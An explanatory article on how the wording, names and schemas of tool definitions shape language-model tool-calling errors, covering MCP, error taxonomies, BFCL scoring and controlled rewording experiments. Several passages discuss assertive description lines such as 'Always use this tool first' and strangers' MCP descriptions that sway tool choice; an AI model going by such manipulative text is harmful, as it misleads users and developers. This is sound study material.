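# How the wording of tool descriptions shapes the tool-use errors of language models

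## What does a model see when it is given a tool?

A large language model takes in text and produces text. On its own, it cannot look up today's temperature, query a company's database or send an email. Tool calling, also known as function calling, lets it do these things through other software. A developer gives the model a list of tools, which are functions that a separate program can run for it. When a request needs a tool, the model writes a tool call, a short structured message that names the tool and supplies its inputs, or arguments. The program reads the message, runs the function and returns the output to the model as more text. Chat assistants use tool calls to search the web, and coding agents use them to write and test software.

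A model has to choose among its tools based on their written descriptions. If a description is vague, exaggerated or wrong, the model may skip a tool it needs, call an unsuitable one, or make up an input value it wasn't given. The model's training and the difficulty of the task can also cause these errors.

### The parts of a tool definition

A tool definition is everything the model receives about a tool. Anthropic's *Define tools*, a guide for developers who build on the company's Claude models, lists three main parts: a name, a description and an input schema. OpenAI's *Function calling* has nearly the same list, with the schema under the heading "parameters". A small weather tool in Anthropic's format could look like this:

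```json
{
  "name": "get_weather",
  "description": "Returns the current weather for one city.",
  "input_schema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "city": {
        "type": "string",
        "description": "City and country, such as Oslo, Norway"
      },
      "unit": { "type": "string", "enum": ["celsius", "fahrenheit"] }
    },
    "required": ["city"]
  }
}
```

The name is an identifier that the model must reproduce exactly to call the tool. The input schema is the machine-readable part, written in JSON Schema, a standard notation for describing the structure of data. Here it defines two parameters, a required city given as text and an optional unit with only two allowed values. The tool description is the part in ordinary language. It includes the sentence at the top and the note on how to write the city, even though that note is inside the schema.

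### One exchange, step by step

Suppose a user asks whether it is cold in Oslo right now. The developer's application sends the question and the weather tool's definition to the company that hosts the model. Software then merges the two into a single text before the model processes anything. Anthropic states that its interface "constructs a special system prompt from the tool definitions", a system prompt being the block of instructions that comes before the conversation. The published template begins with a statement that the model has tools for answering the user. It then gives formatting rules, the tool definitions and the developer's own instructions, in that order. Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude* lists the fixed text at 286 tokens (word fragments) on Claude Opus 5.5, not counting the definitions.

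OpenAI says its software likewise inserts function definitions into the system message, in a syntax used in training. Developers pay for these definitions as they do for any other input text.

With open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, the final text is open to inspection. OpenAI (2025) published the format for its gpt-oss models, and in that format the developer's JSON disappears. A converter rewrites each definition as a line or two of something close to the programming language TypeScript, and the descriptions become comments. The weather tool would reach the model roughly as follows:

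```
// Returns the current weather for one city.
type get_weather = (_: {
// City and country, such as Oslo, Norway
city: string,
unit?: "celsius" | "fahrenheit",
}) => any;
```

The word "any" at the end stands for the output, and the format prescribes it for every tool, so the model can learn beforehand what a tool returns only from the description. Alibaba's Qwen3 models are given the schemas as JSON instead, which the template in Qwen's *Key Concepts* places between a pair of tags inside the system message. Qwen's *Function Calling* describes the technique as "essentially implemented using prompt engineering".

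The model then produces a call, for instance `{"name": "get_weather", "input": {"city": "Oslo, Norway"}}`. The call is generated text, like the rest of the model's output, and has not yet had any effect outside the conversation. The application extracts the name and the argument, runs its own weather function and gets back a result such as "minus 4 degrees, light snow". It appends this result to the conversation and sends the model the definition and the question again, along with the call and the result. The model can then answer that it is cold in Oslo. Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes this procedure as a loop that the application repeats as long as the model's response ends in a request for a tool. A long task may require many repetitions.

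The model never receives the tool's code. Anthropic says that Claude "never receives your implementation", only the schema and whatever the tool returned. Hugging Face's *Tool use*, part of the manual for a popular library of open models, happens to illustrate this. Its sample tool for finding a city's temperature is one line of code that returns 22 for every city, with a comment saying that a real function should look the temperature up. The library builds the definition from the function's name, its argument names and types, and the developer's explanatory note, and ignores the code. The model asks for the temperature in Paris, gets 22, and reports that Paris is at 22°C, with nothing in its prompt to show that the tool returns the same number for every city.

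The same problem arises with tools that are not meant to deceive. If a weather service covers only Europe, or its readings are three hours old, the model cannot take this into account when choosing the tool unless someone has included it in the text. OpenAI suggests that developers use an "intern test", which is to check whether a person could use the function correctly given only what the model was given.

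A few standard tools are an exception because the model learned to use them in training. Anthropic trains Claude on thousands of successful runs with its own definitions of tools for tasks such as running shell commands and editing files. It reports that Claude calls these tools more reliably than custom tools that do the same thing. For a function that a developer wrote last week, the model has only its general training and the definition in the prompt.

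### Definitions from strangers

In the Oslo exchange, one developer wrote both the tool and the application around it. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) separates the two. It is an open standard that lets a server, a program that offers tools, supply them to any AI application that connects to it. Anthropic introduced MCP in late 2024 and donated it a year later to a fund under the Linux Foundation. Anthropic's *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing the Agentic AI Foundation* (2025) reported more than 10,000 active public servers. In July 2026, the standard's maintainers reported on the Model Context Protocol blog (2026) that its main software kits were being downloaded close to half a billion times a month.

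Under the current specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the application sends a `tools/list` request, and the server replies with the names, descriptions and schemas of its tools. When the model asks for one of them, the application sends a `tools/call` request with the tool's name and arguments. Between these two requests, the application copies the descriptions into the model's context next to the user's question, as Hasan, Li and colleagues explain in *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Tool Descriptions Are Smelly!* (2026). Some servers come from companies such as GitHub and PayPal, and independent developers have written many others.

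So the text that guides the model may come from someone unknown to both the user and the application's developer, and it arrives while the application is running. The Model Context Protocol specification also lets a server change its list of tools over time and provides a notification for such changes. It covers the case where two servers each offer a tool called `search`, and leaves the application to distinguish them, for example by adding a prefix to the names. A developer who tests an assistant with one set of descriptions cannot be sure that its users will get the same set.

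### The kinds of error

A call can go wrong in several distinct ways, and the weather tool is enough to illustrate them.

| Error | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Missed call | The user asks how cold Oslo is now. The model answers with a typical winter temperature and calls nothing. |
| Needless call | The user asks what "wind chill" means. The model fetches the weather in Oslo. |
| Wrong-tool call | The developer also offers `get_forecast`. The user asks about tomorrow, and the model calls `get_weather`. |
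| Nonexistent-tool call | The user asks about smog. The model calls `get_air_quality`, a tool that nobody offered it. |
| Wrong argument | The user asks for Oslo in Celsius. The model sends `fahrenheit`. |
| Invented argument | The user asks for the weather and names no place. The model fills in New York. |

Anthropic warns that Claude, particularly its Sonnet models, may respond to "What's the weather?" by calling the tool with New York as the location. The Opus models are much more likely to notice that the location is missing and ask for it. In OpenAI's *How to call functions with chat models*, the developer's instructions forbid assumptions about argument values, and the model asks which city the user means and which unit to use.

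An argument is invented if neither the user, the context nor the tool definition supports it, so a model can fill in a value the user left out without inventing it. In the Hugging Face example, the user mentions only Paris, and the model writes "Paris, France" and picks Celsius. Both values are supported, because most people who say Paris mean the French one and the developer had told the model to use the local unit. "New York" has no such support, and many real requests will fall between these two cases.

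The errors also differ in how easy they are to notice. A call to `get_air_quality` fails at once because an MCP server returns an "Unknown tool" error. A server that checks its inputs will reject a temperature unit of "kelvin" and can include the reason in its error message, which gives the model a chance to correct itself. But the call for New York is valid, so it returns accurate weather for the wrong city without an error. Calling `get_weather` for a question about tomorrow doesn't produce an error either. When the model fails to make a call it should have made, there is no call to check. Anyone who counts errors from a server's logs will therefore count too few, and most of those they miss will be errors of judgment.

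Anything that makes a model more likely to call tools tends to reduce missed calls but increase needless ones. Besides the tool description, the system prompt can have this effect. Anthropic notes that an instruction there to always call a tool first raises tool use. Developers can also forbid calls altogether. Current models seem more prone to needless calls than to missed ones. In *From Text to Voice* (2026), a test of tool calling with spoken requests, most models were more reliable when a request needed a tool than when it did not. Even GPT-Realtime-1.5, one of the more balanced models, got 85.2% of the requests that needed a tool right, compared with 73.1% of those that did not.

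### ToolScan and later taxonomies

An early attempt to sort these failures came from Salesforce. Kokane, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *TOOLSCAN*, gave 13 models 150 requests about such things as patents, films and spaceflight, and compared the calls with solutions that people had annotated. They distinguished seven types of error:

- too few calls to complete the request
- a wrong argument value, or a required argument left out
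- an argument name that does not exist
- an argument of the wrong type, such as the text "True" where the tool expects a logical value
- the same call over and over
- a function name that is not on the list
- output in an invalid format

The most common error was making too few tool calls. When GPT-4 was asked for a film's details and where to stream it, it looked up only the details.

The seven types overlap only partly with the kinds of error in the table. A function name that is not on the list is a nonexistent-tool call. "Too few calls" includes both missed calls and some wrong-tool calls, since Kokane and colleagues found that some models made too few calls because they had confused two tools with similar names. The type for wrong values does not separate, for example, a misreported city from an invented one. Apart from exact repetitions, needless calls hardly appear because the researchers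 removed requests that the available tools could not satisfy, and this leaves a real gap for anyone interested in descriptions that oversell a tool.

Later schemes fill part of this gap. *Enhancing Tool Calling in LLMs with the International Tool Calling Dataset* (2026) divides selection errors into nonexistent tools, missing tools and extra tools. Missing tools made up more than half of the selection errors in each of seven small open models, which agrees with ToolScan. The share of nonexistent tools ranged from under 1% to 38%, so a finding about made-up tools in one model may not hold for another. *ToolCritic* (2025) separates errors in required arguments from errors in optional ones, on the grounds that a mistake in a required argument usually means the model has misread the user or the tool's specification.

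ToolScan's categories remain more useful than its error rates, which describe GPT-4 and its contemporaries. *AgentEscapeBench* (2026) tests models on longer puzzles at four levels of difficulty. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 made no formatting errors in their calls at any level. Even at the hardest level, they left out a required parameter an average of only 0.3, 0.5 and 1.1 times per puzzle, respectively. The older GPT-5 averaged 8.7 such omissions per puzzle at the second level, and MiniMax-M2 averaged 13.4 at the hardest.

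## Why does a tool description act as an instruction?

The model receives the developer's instructions, the tool definitions and the user's question as one sequence of tokens, and computes a probability for every possible next token. Software picks one and adds it to the sequence, and the process repeats until the answer or the tool call is complete.

In the Oslo example, the probability of the whole call is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from everything before it. The early tokens determine whether the model makes a call, the next ones name the tool, and the rest supply the arguments. The sentence "Returns the current weather for one city" is part of the input at every step. If a developer rewrites it, some of the probabilities change, and the call may change too.

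Other text in the prompt, such as a recipe, also shifts the probabilities of what a model writes. A tool description acts as an instruction because models are trained to produce answers that follow directions and calls that match the definitions. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, gave a list of 15 tools to two versions of Google's small Gemma 3 4B model. The version without instruction tuning, the training stage that teaches a model to respond to requests, named the right tool 73% of the time, while the tuned version did so 100% of the time. Alibaba's Qwen 3 4B wrote calls well even without that stage, so a model can learn this earlier in its training.

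### What the definition adds to the decision to call

Gong, Han and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, took this decision apart in Qwen3-8B. That model opens every tool call with a special marker, so its first token shows whether it is calling a tool. The researchers built pairs of coding requests that differed in one verb, such as "write" and "discuss", and kept the pairs in which the verb flipped the decision. The rest of the prompt had three parts: a description of the model's role, the tool definition, and a format template showing how to write a call. Removing parts one at a time gave these average probabilities of a call on 200 tasks:

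| Fixed text in the prompt | Neutral request | Request to discuss or analyse |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Role, tool definition and format template | 0.85 | 0.004 |
| Role and format template | 0.95 | 0.41 |
| Format template only | 1.00 | 0.995 |
| Role and tool definition | almost 0 | almost 0 |

The format template alone makes the model call a tool regardless of the request. Adding the definition to the role and the template mostly stops unneeded calls. For requests to discuss code, the chance of a call falls from 41% to less than 1%. Part of this drop comes from the added length, since unrelated text as long as the definition also reduced unneeded calls somewhat.

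Verbs like "discuss" activate features (recurring patterns of activity inside the model) that suppress tool calls. When Gong and colleagues switched off five of these features, out of about 655,000, the model called the tool on 25.5% of the analysis requests, although the wording had not changed. In all seven models they examined, suppression of calls outweighed promotion. This fits the needless calls that current models make, since a model that calls tools by default avoids needless calls only when something suppresses them. However, the experiment removed the whole definition, so it cannot show which of its words caused the effect.

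### The selection rule

Once a call is under way, the model has to name a tool. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Docs to Descriptions*, write this step as a formula. They divide a tool into its visible metadata (the name, description and schema) and its implementation, the hidden code. The model selects the tool with the highest probability given the request and the metadata:

```
chosen tool = the tool t that maximises
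              P(t | request, name of t, description of t, schema of t)
```

The model can also select no tool. In this scheme, it misses a call when the right tool's probability falls below a threshold, which Wang and colleagues attribute to descriptions that are not specific enough. It calls the wrong tool when another tool scores higher, which they attribute to descriptions that are too general or ambiguous.

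Suppose a user asks whether it will snow in Oslo tomorrow, and the developer offers both `get_weather` and `get_forecast`. If the description of `get_weather` is just "Gets weather information", the model might call it with probability 0.55 and `get_forecast` with probability 0.45 (these numbers are made up), which makes the wrong tool the more likely choice. Adding "Current conditions only" to that description might change the probabilities to 0.10 and 0.90, even though the code of both tools stays the same.

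The formula simplifies a little by scoring each tool on its own metadata. A real prompt contains all the definitions together, so a tool's chances of being chosen also depend on the other tools and their order. *OSWorld-MCP* (2025), a benchmark for agents that operate a computer, normally lists its tools alphabetically. When it shuffled the list, results hardly changed on tasks where tools help but changed considerably on tasks where they do not. The word "maximises" is also a simplification, because many applications sample from the probabilities instead of always taking the most likely token, so the same request can produce different calls.

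Wang and colleagues also assert that the match in meaning between request and description "predominantly" determines the probability. That does not follow from the formula, which also includes the tool's name, its schema and the model's learned parameters, which encode anything the model learned about similar tools. Determining how much each contributes requires experiments.

### A specification and a prompt

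Hasan and colleagues argue that a tool description is both a specification, because it defines what the tool does and what inputs it accepts, and a prompt, because it shapes the model's reasoning about what to do next. In ordinary software these roles are separate. A mistake in a manual may mislead a programmer, but the program runs as before, and the programmer can test it or read the code. With tool calling, the description is part of the input to the model that makes the calls.

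Hasan and colleagues give the example of a popular server for Yahoo Finance. Its tool for historical share prices has a `period` parameter, and the description mentions "start and end" as an alternative without giving exact parameter names or a date format. In their scenario, users ask about a few weeks around last March, and the model requests several years of prices because `period` is the only option it has been shown how to use. When a modified version of the server names `start_date` and `end_date` and gives the format, the model starts to request only the dates it needs. The scenario is an illustration with a fictional engineer, not a measurement, but it shows how one omission can both leave a tool underspecified and steer the model's choice of parameters.

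The two roles come apart most clearly in single sentences. Here are three that a developer might write for the weather tool:

- "Returns the current weather for one city."
- "Use this for conditions right now; for later dates, use `get_forecast`."
- "Always use this tool first for the best results."

"Returns the current weather" states a fact that anyone can check by running the tool. It guides the model only indirectly, because the model must infer that the tool doesn't suit a question about tomorrow. "Use this for conditions right now" states directly when to call the tool, so it should make the model more likely to call it for some requests and less likely for others. Under the quality standard that Wang and colleagues compiled, a description should state both what the tool is for and when to call it.

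Assertive wording such as "Always use this tool first" is empty as a specification because it states no fact about the tool and sets no condition on the request. Nothing in the code could show it to be false. But it has the same form as a developer's genuine instructions, which the model has learned to follow. The selection rule has no term for whether a sentence is informative, so an uninformative sentence can still raise the probability that the model selects the tool. If it does, it may work just as well for requests that the tool cannot serve.

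### Names and memory

A description is rarely the model's only clue. Someone who saw `get_weather(city)` with no description would guess correctly what it does. *ToolSandbox* (2024), an early benchmark, included settings that scramble the tool's name or delete its summary, argument explanations or argument types, on the reasoning that a good model could recover the missing information from what remained. This redundancy is the main reason it is hard to tell which part matters most.

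Some of the evidence that names affect tool use comes from small models. In *Hammer*, Lin, Wen and colleagues (2024) tested a Salesforce model of about a billion parameters, built for tool calling, after replacing the test's function and parameter names with random strings. The descriptions still contained everything the model needed, yet its score dropped sharply. The researchers thought the model had learned to use particular names in particular ways. For example, a model that has often used a parameter called `timeout` with a whole number of seconds may keep doing so when a new tool's description asks for text such as "10s".

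As a remedy, the researchers masked the function and parameter names in the training data for their Hammer models, replacing them with random strings. They also moved default values into the parameter descriptions and changed the correct answers to match. The models could then choose correctly only by using the descriptions. When the researchers masked the names in the test, Hammer's score fell much less. So the weight a model gives to names depends partly on its training data, and developers can change that weight.

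Lee, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools*, took the opposite approach and fitted the names to the model. Their method, PA-Tool, gives a model the description of a tool or parameter and has it generate 32 candidate names. It then keeps the candidate with the most close variants among the others, on the theory that a name the model generates repeatedly is familiar from training. With the new names and unchanged descriptions, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B went from 58.1% to 68.6% on choosing tools in the RoTBench benchmark. On a test of recognizing when no tool fits, the smaller Llama 3.2 3B rose from 43.6% to 60.6%. Gains were smaller on average for large models, and a few scores fell.

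These gains may not be due to familiarity alone. Much of the benefit seems to come from more informative names. Some of the original names were brand names that didn't explain what the tool does, such as "Figlet", which PA-Tool changed to `ascii_converter`. The model wrote each new name from the tool's description, so the name briefly summarized it. Human annotators preferred the new names in about half of the comparisons and the old ones in a tenth. Llama 3.1 8B gained nearly as much when two people with software experience renamed the tools by hand. On telling similar tools apart, it scored 61.5% with the original names, 69.3% with the human ones and 70.4% with PA-Tool's.

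*Understanding and Mitigating Hallucination Escape in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Qi, Tang and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence for memory. The researchers gave six models 300 requests, ten times each, without listing any tools. On average, 61% to 78% of a model's answers to a request named the same tool, so the models had expectations about the tool's name before they were offered one. Errors stayed low when the tool provided matched the expectation, but rose when the researchers substituted an equivalent tool with another name and a reworded description. The increase was largest where the expectation had been strongest.

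In a separate comparison, Qi and colleagues changed one thing at a time on about a thousand requests. With the original definitions, Llama 3.1 8B chose a wrong or nonexistent tool 22.7% of the time. Rewriting the correct tool's description raised this to 31.5%, and replacing the tool with an equivalent one under a different name raised it to 50.4%. Qwen 3.5 9B showed almost the same pattern. Four stronger recent models had error rates of 4% to 9% with the original tools and 20% to 31% after the replacement.

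### Do names matter more than descriptions?

Those figures alone suggest that they do, but other experiments point the other way. *Automating Android Build Repair* (2025) tested an agent that fixes Android apps that fail to compile. The agent succeeded in 74.0% of cases with its normal tools and in 73.5% when the researchers replaced the tool names with labels such as `tool_A`. When they masked the key words in the descriptions instead, it succeeded in 63.4%. Wu and colleagues renamed their 15 tools `tool_00` to `tool_14` and kept the descriptions and parameter lists. Qwen 3 4B and Llama 3.1 8B still chose correctly every time, although Gemma 3 4B fell from 100% to 80%.

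What a model remembers about a tool from training also has limited influence on whether it chooses that tool. *BiasBusters* (2025) examined how models choose among services that do the same job and found that the best predictor of a choice was how similar in meaning the description was to the request. Extra training on text about one service made the model choose it more often, but that service never came close to dominating the model's choices.

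A larger study found that neither names nor descriptions mattered much. In *Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents*, Liu, Tan and colleagues (2026) rewrote a set of 168 operations in many equivalent ways and tested models on 2,748 tasks. Qwen3 4B completed 77% of the tasks with the original definitions and 78% with every description deleted. Meaningless function names hurt only the smallest Qwen2.5 model. Adding a category prefix to the names made little difference to the nine open models, though two closed models did worse with it. Structural changes did far more damage. Merging many functions into a single tool lowered scores by a median of 19 points.

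The results disagree less than they appear to, because the experiments changed different things. Liu and colleagues deleted descriptions but left readable names, while the Android test masked names but left readable descriptions, so the remaining text could make up for some or all of the loss. Qi and colleagues reworded the description without changing its meaning, which is a much milder change than giving a tool an unexpected name. Their figures therefore show that models are sensitive to names, but not that descriptions carry less information.

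A tool's name is also both a clue to what the tool does and a string that the model must reproduce exactly. A model can interpret the request and the description correctly and still call a nonexistent tool by writing a familiar name such as `fetch_weather`. Lee and colleagues saw errors related to both roles in Llama 3.1 8B. Better names cut plausible but nonexistent tool names by 80% and confusions between similar tools by only 24%. Liu and colleagues returned an error message after an invalid call and let the model try again, so calling a nonexistent tool did not necessarily count as a failure. That probably explains some of the difference between their results and those of Qi and colleagues.

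*Looking Is Not Picking* (Chen, 2026) found a similar pattern in attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier tokens when it computes the next one. The paper examined 198 wrong choices by three small models on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a widely used test of tool calls. In 80% of them, the correct tool's definition received the most attention, against 21% expected by chance. The models had processed the right definition but then named a different tool. Moving the correct tool to the top of the list fixed only 18% of the failures, and listing it twice fixed 17%.

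Chen then artificially increased the attention to the correct definition, which repaired 91% of the failures and spoiled 3% of the choices that had been right. Applying the same boost to the description without the name repaired 44% but spoiled 39%. The description's text evidently influences the choice by itself, but the name tokens seem to play a large part in turning a match into a call. Chen repeated and moved definitions without rewording them, so the failure of those repairs is not evidence against better wording.

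The objection is right about small models and unfamiliar names, and Wang and colleagues overstate their case when they treat the description as dominant everywhere. But a name is also text in the prompt, and it affects the model in the same way as the description. Names are also too short to include much detail. The name `get_weather` can lead a model to draw on every weather tool in its training data, but the model can't learn from those that this tool covers only Europe and returns readings that are three hours old.

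## How is the effect of wording measured?

Measuring the effect of wording requires two scores, one for the text of a tool description and one for the model's behaviour after reading it. An experiment changes the text, keeps everything else the same and compares the behaviour. This is difficult to do well. For example, the experiments on names and descriptions seemed to contradict each other largely because they had changed different things.

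### Grading the text

Hasan and colleagues built a grading scheme from Anthropic's documentation and 15 other sources, which an AI research agent found. The 15 were mostly tutorials, blog posts and online discussions, but included three research articles. Two of the researchers read the sources separately and agreed closely on what each one recommended. Nine of the 15 recommended stating the tool's purpose in its description, but only two recommended stating its limitations.

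The resulting scheme has six components, each with a score from 1 to 5. A 3 is the lowest acceptable score.

| Component | Score of 1 | Score of 3 | Score of 5 | Tools with this defect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Purpose | Unclear or missing | Basic explanation, no detail on behaviour | Precise on function, behaviour and output | 56% |
| Guidelines | No advice on use | Context implied, no clear boundaries | Says when to use the tool and when not to | 89.3% |
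| Limitations | None mentioned | Vague or incomplete | Clear on scope and on what the tool does not return | 89.8% |
| Parameter explanation | None, or only in the schema | Basic facts, but not what each input changes | Type, meaning, effect and default of every input | 84.3% |
| Length and completeness | A phrase or fragment | Two or three fairly complete sentences | Four or more substantial sentences | 79.1% |
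| Examples | Examples with no explanation | An even mix of the two | Explanation that would suffice without examples | 77.9% |

Three small models from different developers (GPT-4.1 mini, Claude Haiku 3.5 and Qwen3-30B-A3B) separately score every description. If the average score for a component is below 3, the description counts as defective in that component. The models agreed well on five components, with the highest agreement on parameter explanations (0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement), and moderately on examples (0.62).

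Hasan and colleagues applied the scheme to 856 tools on 103 MCP servers, and the last column of the table gives the results. They found at least one defect in 97.1% of the descriptions. Servers run by organisations such as GitHub and PayPal showed no statistically significant advantage over those run by volunteers. The full description of PayPal's invoice tool was "Creates PayPal Invoice Link."

The 97.1% figure sounds worse than it is, because a description counts as defective if it falls short on any one component, and the components overlap. The weather tool's whole description, for example, is "Returns the current weather for one city." It is one short sentence, with no guidance on when to use the tool and no mention of limitations. The city parameter is explained only in the schema, and that scores a 1 under the scoring instructions, even though the model reads the schema too. The tool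 would probably have four defects, yet most models could use it to look up a city's weather. The papers call a defect a "smell", a software engineering term for a weakness that may cause trouble later.

The figure for purpose is more informative, since a model can hardly choose well among tools if it cannot tell what they do. But the 56% depends on the threshold the researchers chose. Two of the three graders gave the purpose of the `airbnb_search` tool a 3 and the other gave it a 2. The average of 2.7 counted as a defect, although a majority vote would have passed it. Hasan and colleagues acknowledge that the threshold is subjective. They defend using models as graders on the grounds that models are the ones that read tool descriptions. But an experiment is needed to show that low scores lead to errors, since agreement among three models does not establish this.

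### Comparing the text with the code

A grader that sees only a tool's description cannot tell whether the description is true. Wang and colleagues therefore compared descriptions with the code behind them on 10,831 MCP servers collected by March 2025. GPT-4o mini read each pair and listed the problems it found. The researchers grouped these problems into 18 categories under four headings: accuracy, functionality, completeness and conciseness.

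The most common problem, with 7,894 cases, was a tool name that other tools also used. That is about 73% of the collection, but it is a problem with names, and it matters only when an application connects to both servers. The next most common ones concern the descriptions themselves:

- a confusing account of what the tool does (3,572 cases)
- a wrong meaning for a parameter (3,449)
- no description of what the tool returns (3,093)
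- no statement of when to use the tool (2,972)
- clutter with irrelevant details (2,904)

There were also 572 descriptions of behaviour that the code did not have, and 931 cases in which the code did something the description left out. A scheme that grades only the text would miss all of these, so a confident, detailed but false description could score 5 on every component that Hasan and colleagues use.

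Hasan and colleagues found poor or missing guidance on use in 89.3% of tools, whereas Wang and colleagues found missing guidance in 2,972 cases and confusing guidance in 1,583, together at most 42% of their collection. The surveys' methods probably explain much of this gap. A grader with a checklist must score every component, while a model that looks for problems in general reports only those it detects. The standards also conflict on length, since four substantial sentences earn top marks in one scheme but some of them could count as clutter in the other.

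Both surveys are evidence that many public tool descriptions leave out information a model needs, but neither reliably measures what percentage are bad enough to cause errors. The second survey also relied on one small model to read the code, so it may have counted some parameter meanings as wrong only because the model misread the code.

### Scoring a tool call

The most common measure of behaviour is the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a benchmark that combines tools written by experts with tools contributed by users (Patil, Mao and colleagues, 2025). Its third version had 4,951 items, about four-fifths of which were single exchanges, according to *LoopTool* (2025). The fourth version added tests of web search, memory and sensitivity to format, according to BFCL's PyPI page.

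Inspect Evals' *BFCL* reproduces one item in full. A user has a die that lands on six 60% of the time and asks for the odds of exactly five sixes in 20 rolls. The model has one tool, `calc_binomial_probability`, with parameters for the number of trials, the number of successes and the probability of success. The expected call is:

```
calc_binomial_probability(n=20, k=5, p=0.6)
```

BFCL usually parses the model's call into an abstract syntax tree, a structured representation of its parts, and compares it with the expected call. The function name must match exactly, including capital letters, as *UniACE* (2026) explains in restating the rules. Spacing and the order of named arguments don't matter, but the arguments' types and values do. If a model overlooked the 60% and assumed an ordinary die, with a probability of one in six, its call would run without an error but return about 12.9% instead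 of the correct 0.13% or so. The comparison catches this mistake, which a server's log would not show.

Matching can also reject a call that works. A model might count the rolls that are not sixes and ask for 15 successes with a probability of 0.4. In 20 rolls, getting 15 without a six is the same event as getting five sixes, so the tool returns the same probability. Comparing the call with the expected arguments would reject it, although a check on the result should accept it.

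### Items where no tool fits

BFCL also tests for needless calls by including requests that none of the offered tools can handle. The correct response is to make no call. *Bielik 11B v2 Technical Report* (2025), which describes a Polish language model, explains that a model may either say why no function applies or simply reply in words. Other items test for missed calls by checking that the model makes a call when a tool is relevant, whether or not the argument values are right.

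Either score is misleading on its own. *ToLeaP* (2025) tested several very small models on BFCL. Llama 3.2 1B failed to produce any usable calls, so it scored 100% on the items where no tool fits and 0% on every category that required a call. Qwen2 1.5B made a call on 89% of the user-contributed items where a tool was relevant, but avoided making one on only 34% of those where none was.

Experiments on wording therefore need both kinds of item. A developer who adds "Always use this tool first" to a description and tests it only on requests that need the tool will see any missed calls that this prevents, but none of the needless calls that it causes. (The next section takes up the evidence on whether wording has these effects.)

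### Errors in the scoring itself

In *Switchcraft*, Agarwal, Namyar and colleagues (2026) studied calls that BFCL's checker had rejected and found several recurring faults in the checker. It rejects a list whose items aren't in the expected order, even when the order doesn't matter. It is strict about punctuation and time formats. It also requires every parameter in the answer key, including those the model can safely omit because the tool has a suitable default.

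These faults make little difference on BFCL's own single-exchange items. The researchers wrote a more tolerant checker and ran both on 2,351 answers from GPT-5.3-chat. The new checker accepted 67 calls that BFCL's rejected and rejected 6 that BFCL's accepted, which raised the model's score from 84.1% to 86.7%. The original checker was nearly useless on other collections. On ConFETTI, for example, it accepted none of 506 answers, while the corrected version accepted 53%.

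If the answer key is wrong for some item, both descriptions usually lose that item, so the error need not distort the comparison between them. Scoring errors that depend on the wording are more likely to distort it. Suppose a developer improves the weather tool's description by adding that the unit defaults to Celsius. Given this description, a model may reasonably leave the unit out of its call. If the answer key lists Celsius, BFCL's checker will count the call as wrong, and the better description will get a lower score. A description can also gain unfairly, for instance by leading the model to write a date in the key's format when the tool would have accepted others.

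### Running the call and checking the outcome

The alternative is to run the calls and check what they accomplished. For its longer conversations, BFCL gives the model simulated systems, such as a file system or a trading account, and compares their state with the expected state at the end of each turn. A model that makes a failed call and then corrects it can still pass. Hasan and colleagues used the MCP-Universe benchmark, which has 231 tasks on real MCP servers and an average of 3.3 automatic checks per task. A task counts as a success only if it passes all of its checks.

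Outcome checks can also give wrong verdicts. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues, 2026), three experts reviewed 496 task records from four benchmarks, including BFCL, and disagreed with the official verdict in 92 cases (18.5%). Some checks required a particular sequence of steps when another would have worked, and some compared the final state too rigidly. Checks also sometimes wrongly pass an agent because nothing changed. For example, if a task requires an agent to leave a booking alone, an agent that does nothing will pass.

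Some benchmarks use another language model to judge success, which can add a lot of random variation to the scores. Vaghasiya and colleagues evaluated the same setup 23 times on one such benchmark, LiveMCPBench, and got scores from 57.9% to 76.8%. If a researcher ran that benchmark once with the old descriptions and once with the new ones, the score could rise ten points by chance. *Notation Matters* (2026) uses BFCL partly because its fixed matching rules avoid this variation.

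The better method depends on the research question. Matching examines the call itself, so it can distinguish a wrong tool from a wrong argument. The choices of tool and argument are also what a description most directly affects. Outcome checks are closer to what users care about, but they also reflect how well the model plans, recovers from errors and interprets results, so a real effect of wording can go undetected.

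### Changing only the description

A fair test changes only the wording of the description and keeps the model, the requests, the code and the rest of the tool definition the same. Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, did this with BFCL items that offer a single tool. They added a second version of the tool with the same parameters and an edited description. The names of the two versions ended in 1 and 2, and the model could use either or both. For each version they computed a "correct usage rate", the share of items in which the model called that version at least once with correct arguments and never with incorrect ones.

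Because the two copies do the same thing, neither choice is an error. The design measures preference, which can show whether a sentence influences the model at all. An experiment by Wang and colleagues, in which five servers offered equivalent tools, also measures preference. To find out whether a sentence causes errors, researchers need a set of tools in which only one suits the request.

Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Rewrite Tool Descriptions for Reliable LLM-Agent Tool Use*, rewrote tool descriptions while holding the schemas fixed. Before the comparison began, they corrected some schemas that did not match what the servers accepted. Otherwise, the corrections could have produced gains that looked like the effect of better wording.

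Hasan and colleagues ran both the old and the new descriptions on only one of their four models, Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B, using the same servers for both. For the other three, they ran only the new descriptions and took the figures for the old ones from the original MCP-Universe study, because running the whole benchmark was expensive. They also replaced the original search server, whose free quota was too small, so any change in those three models' web-search results could come from the new server, the new descriptions or both.

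### Testing both orders

Models also respond to the position of a tool in the list. Faghih and colleagues checked this by giving models two copies with identical descriptions:

| Share of items | GPT-4.1 | Qwen2.5-7B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First tool used correctly | 80.2% | 76.7% |
| Second tool used correctly | 13.6% | 0.0% |
| At least one used correctly | 81.0% | 76.7% |

Qwen2.5-7B never called the second tool correctly. GPT-4.1 did so fairly often, but in nearly all of those cases it had also called the first tool correctly. In the last row, the share of items with at least one correct tool is only 0.8 points higher than the share for the first tool.

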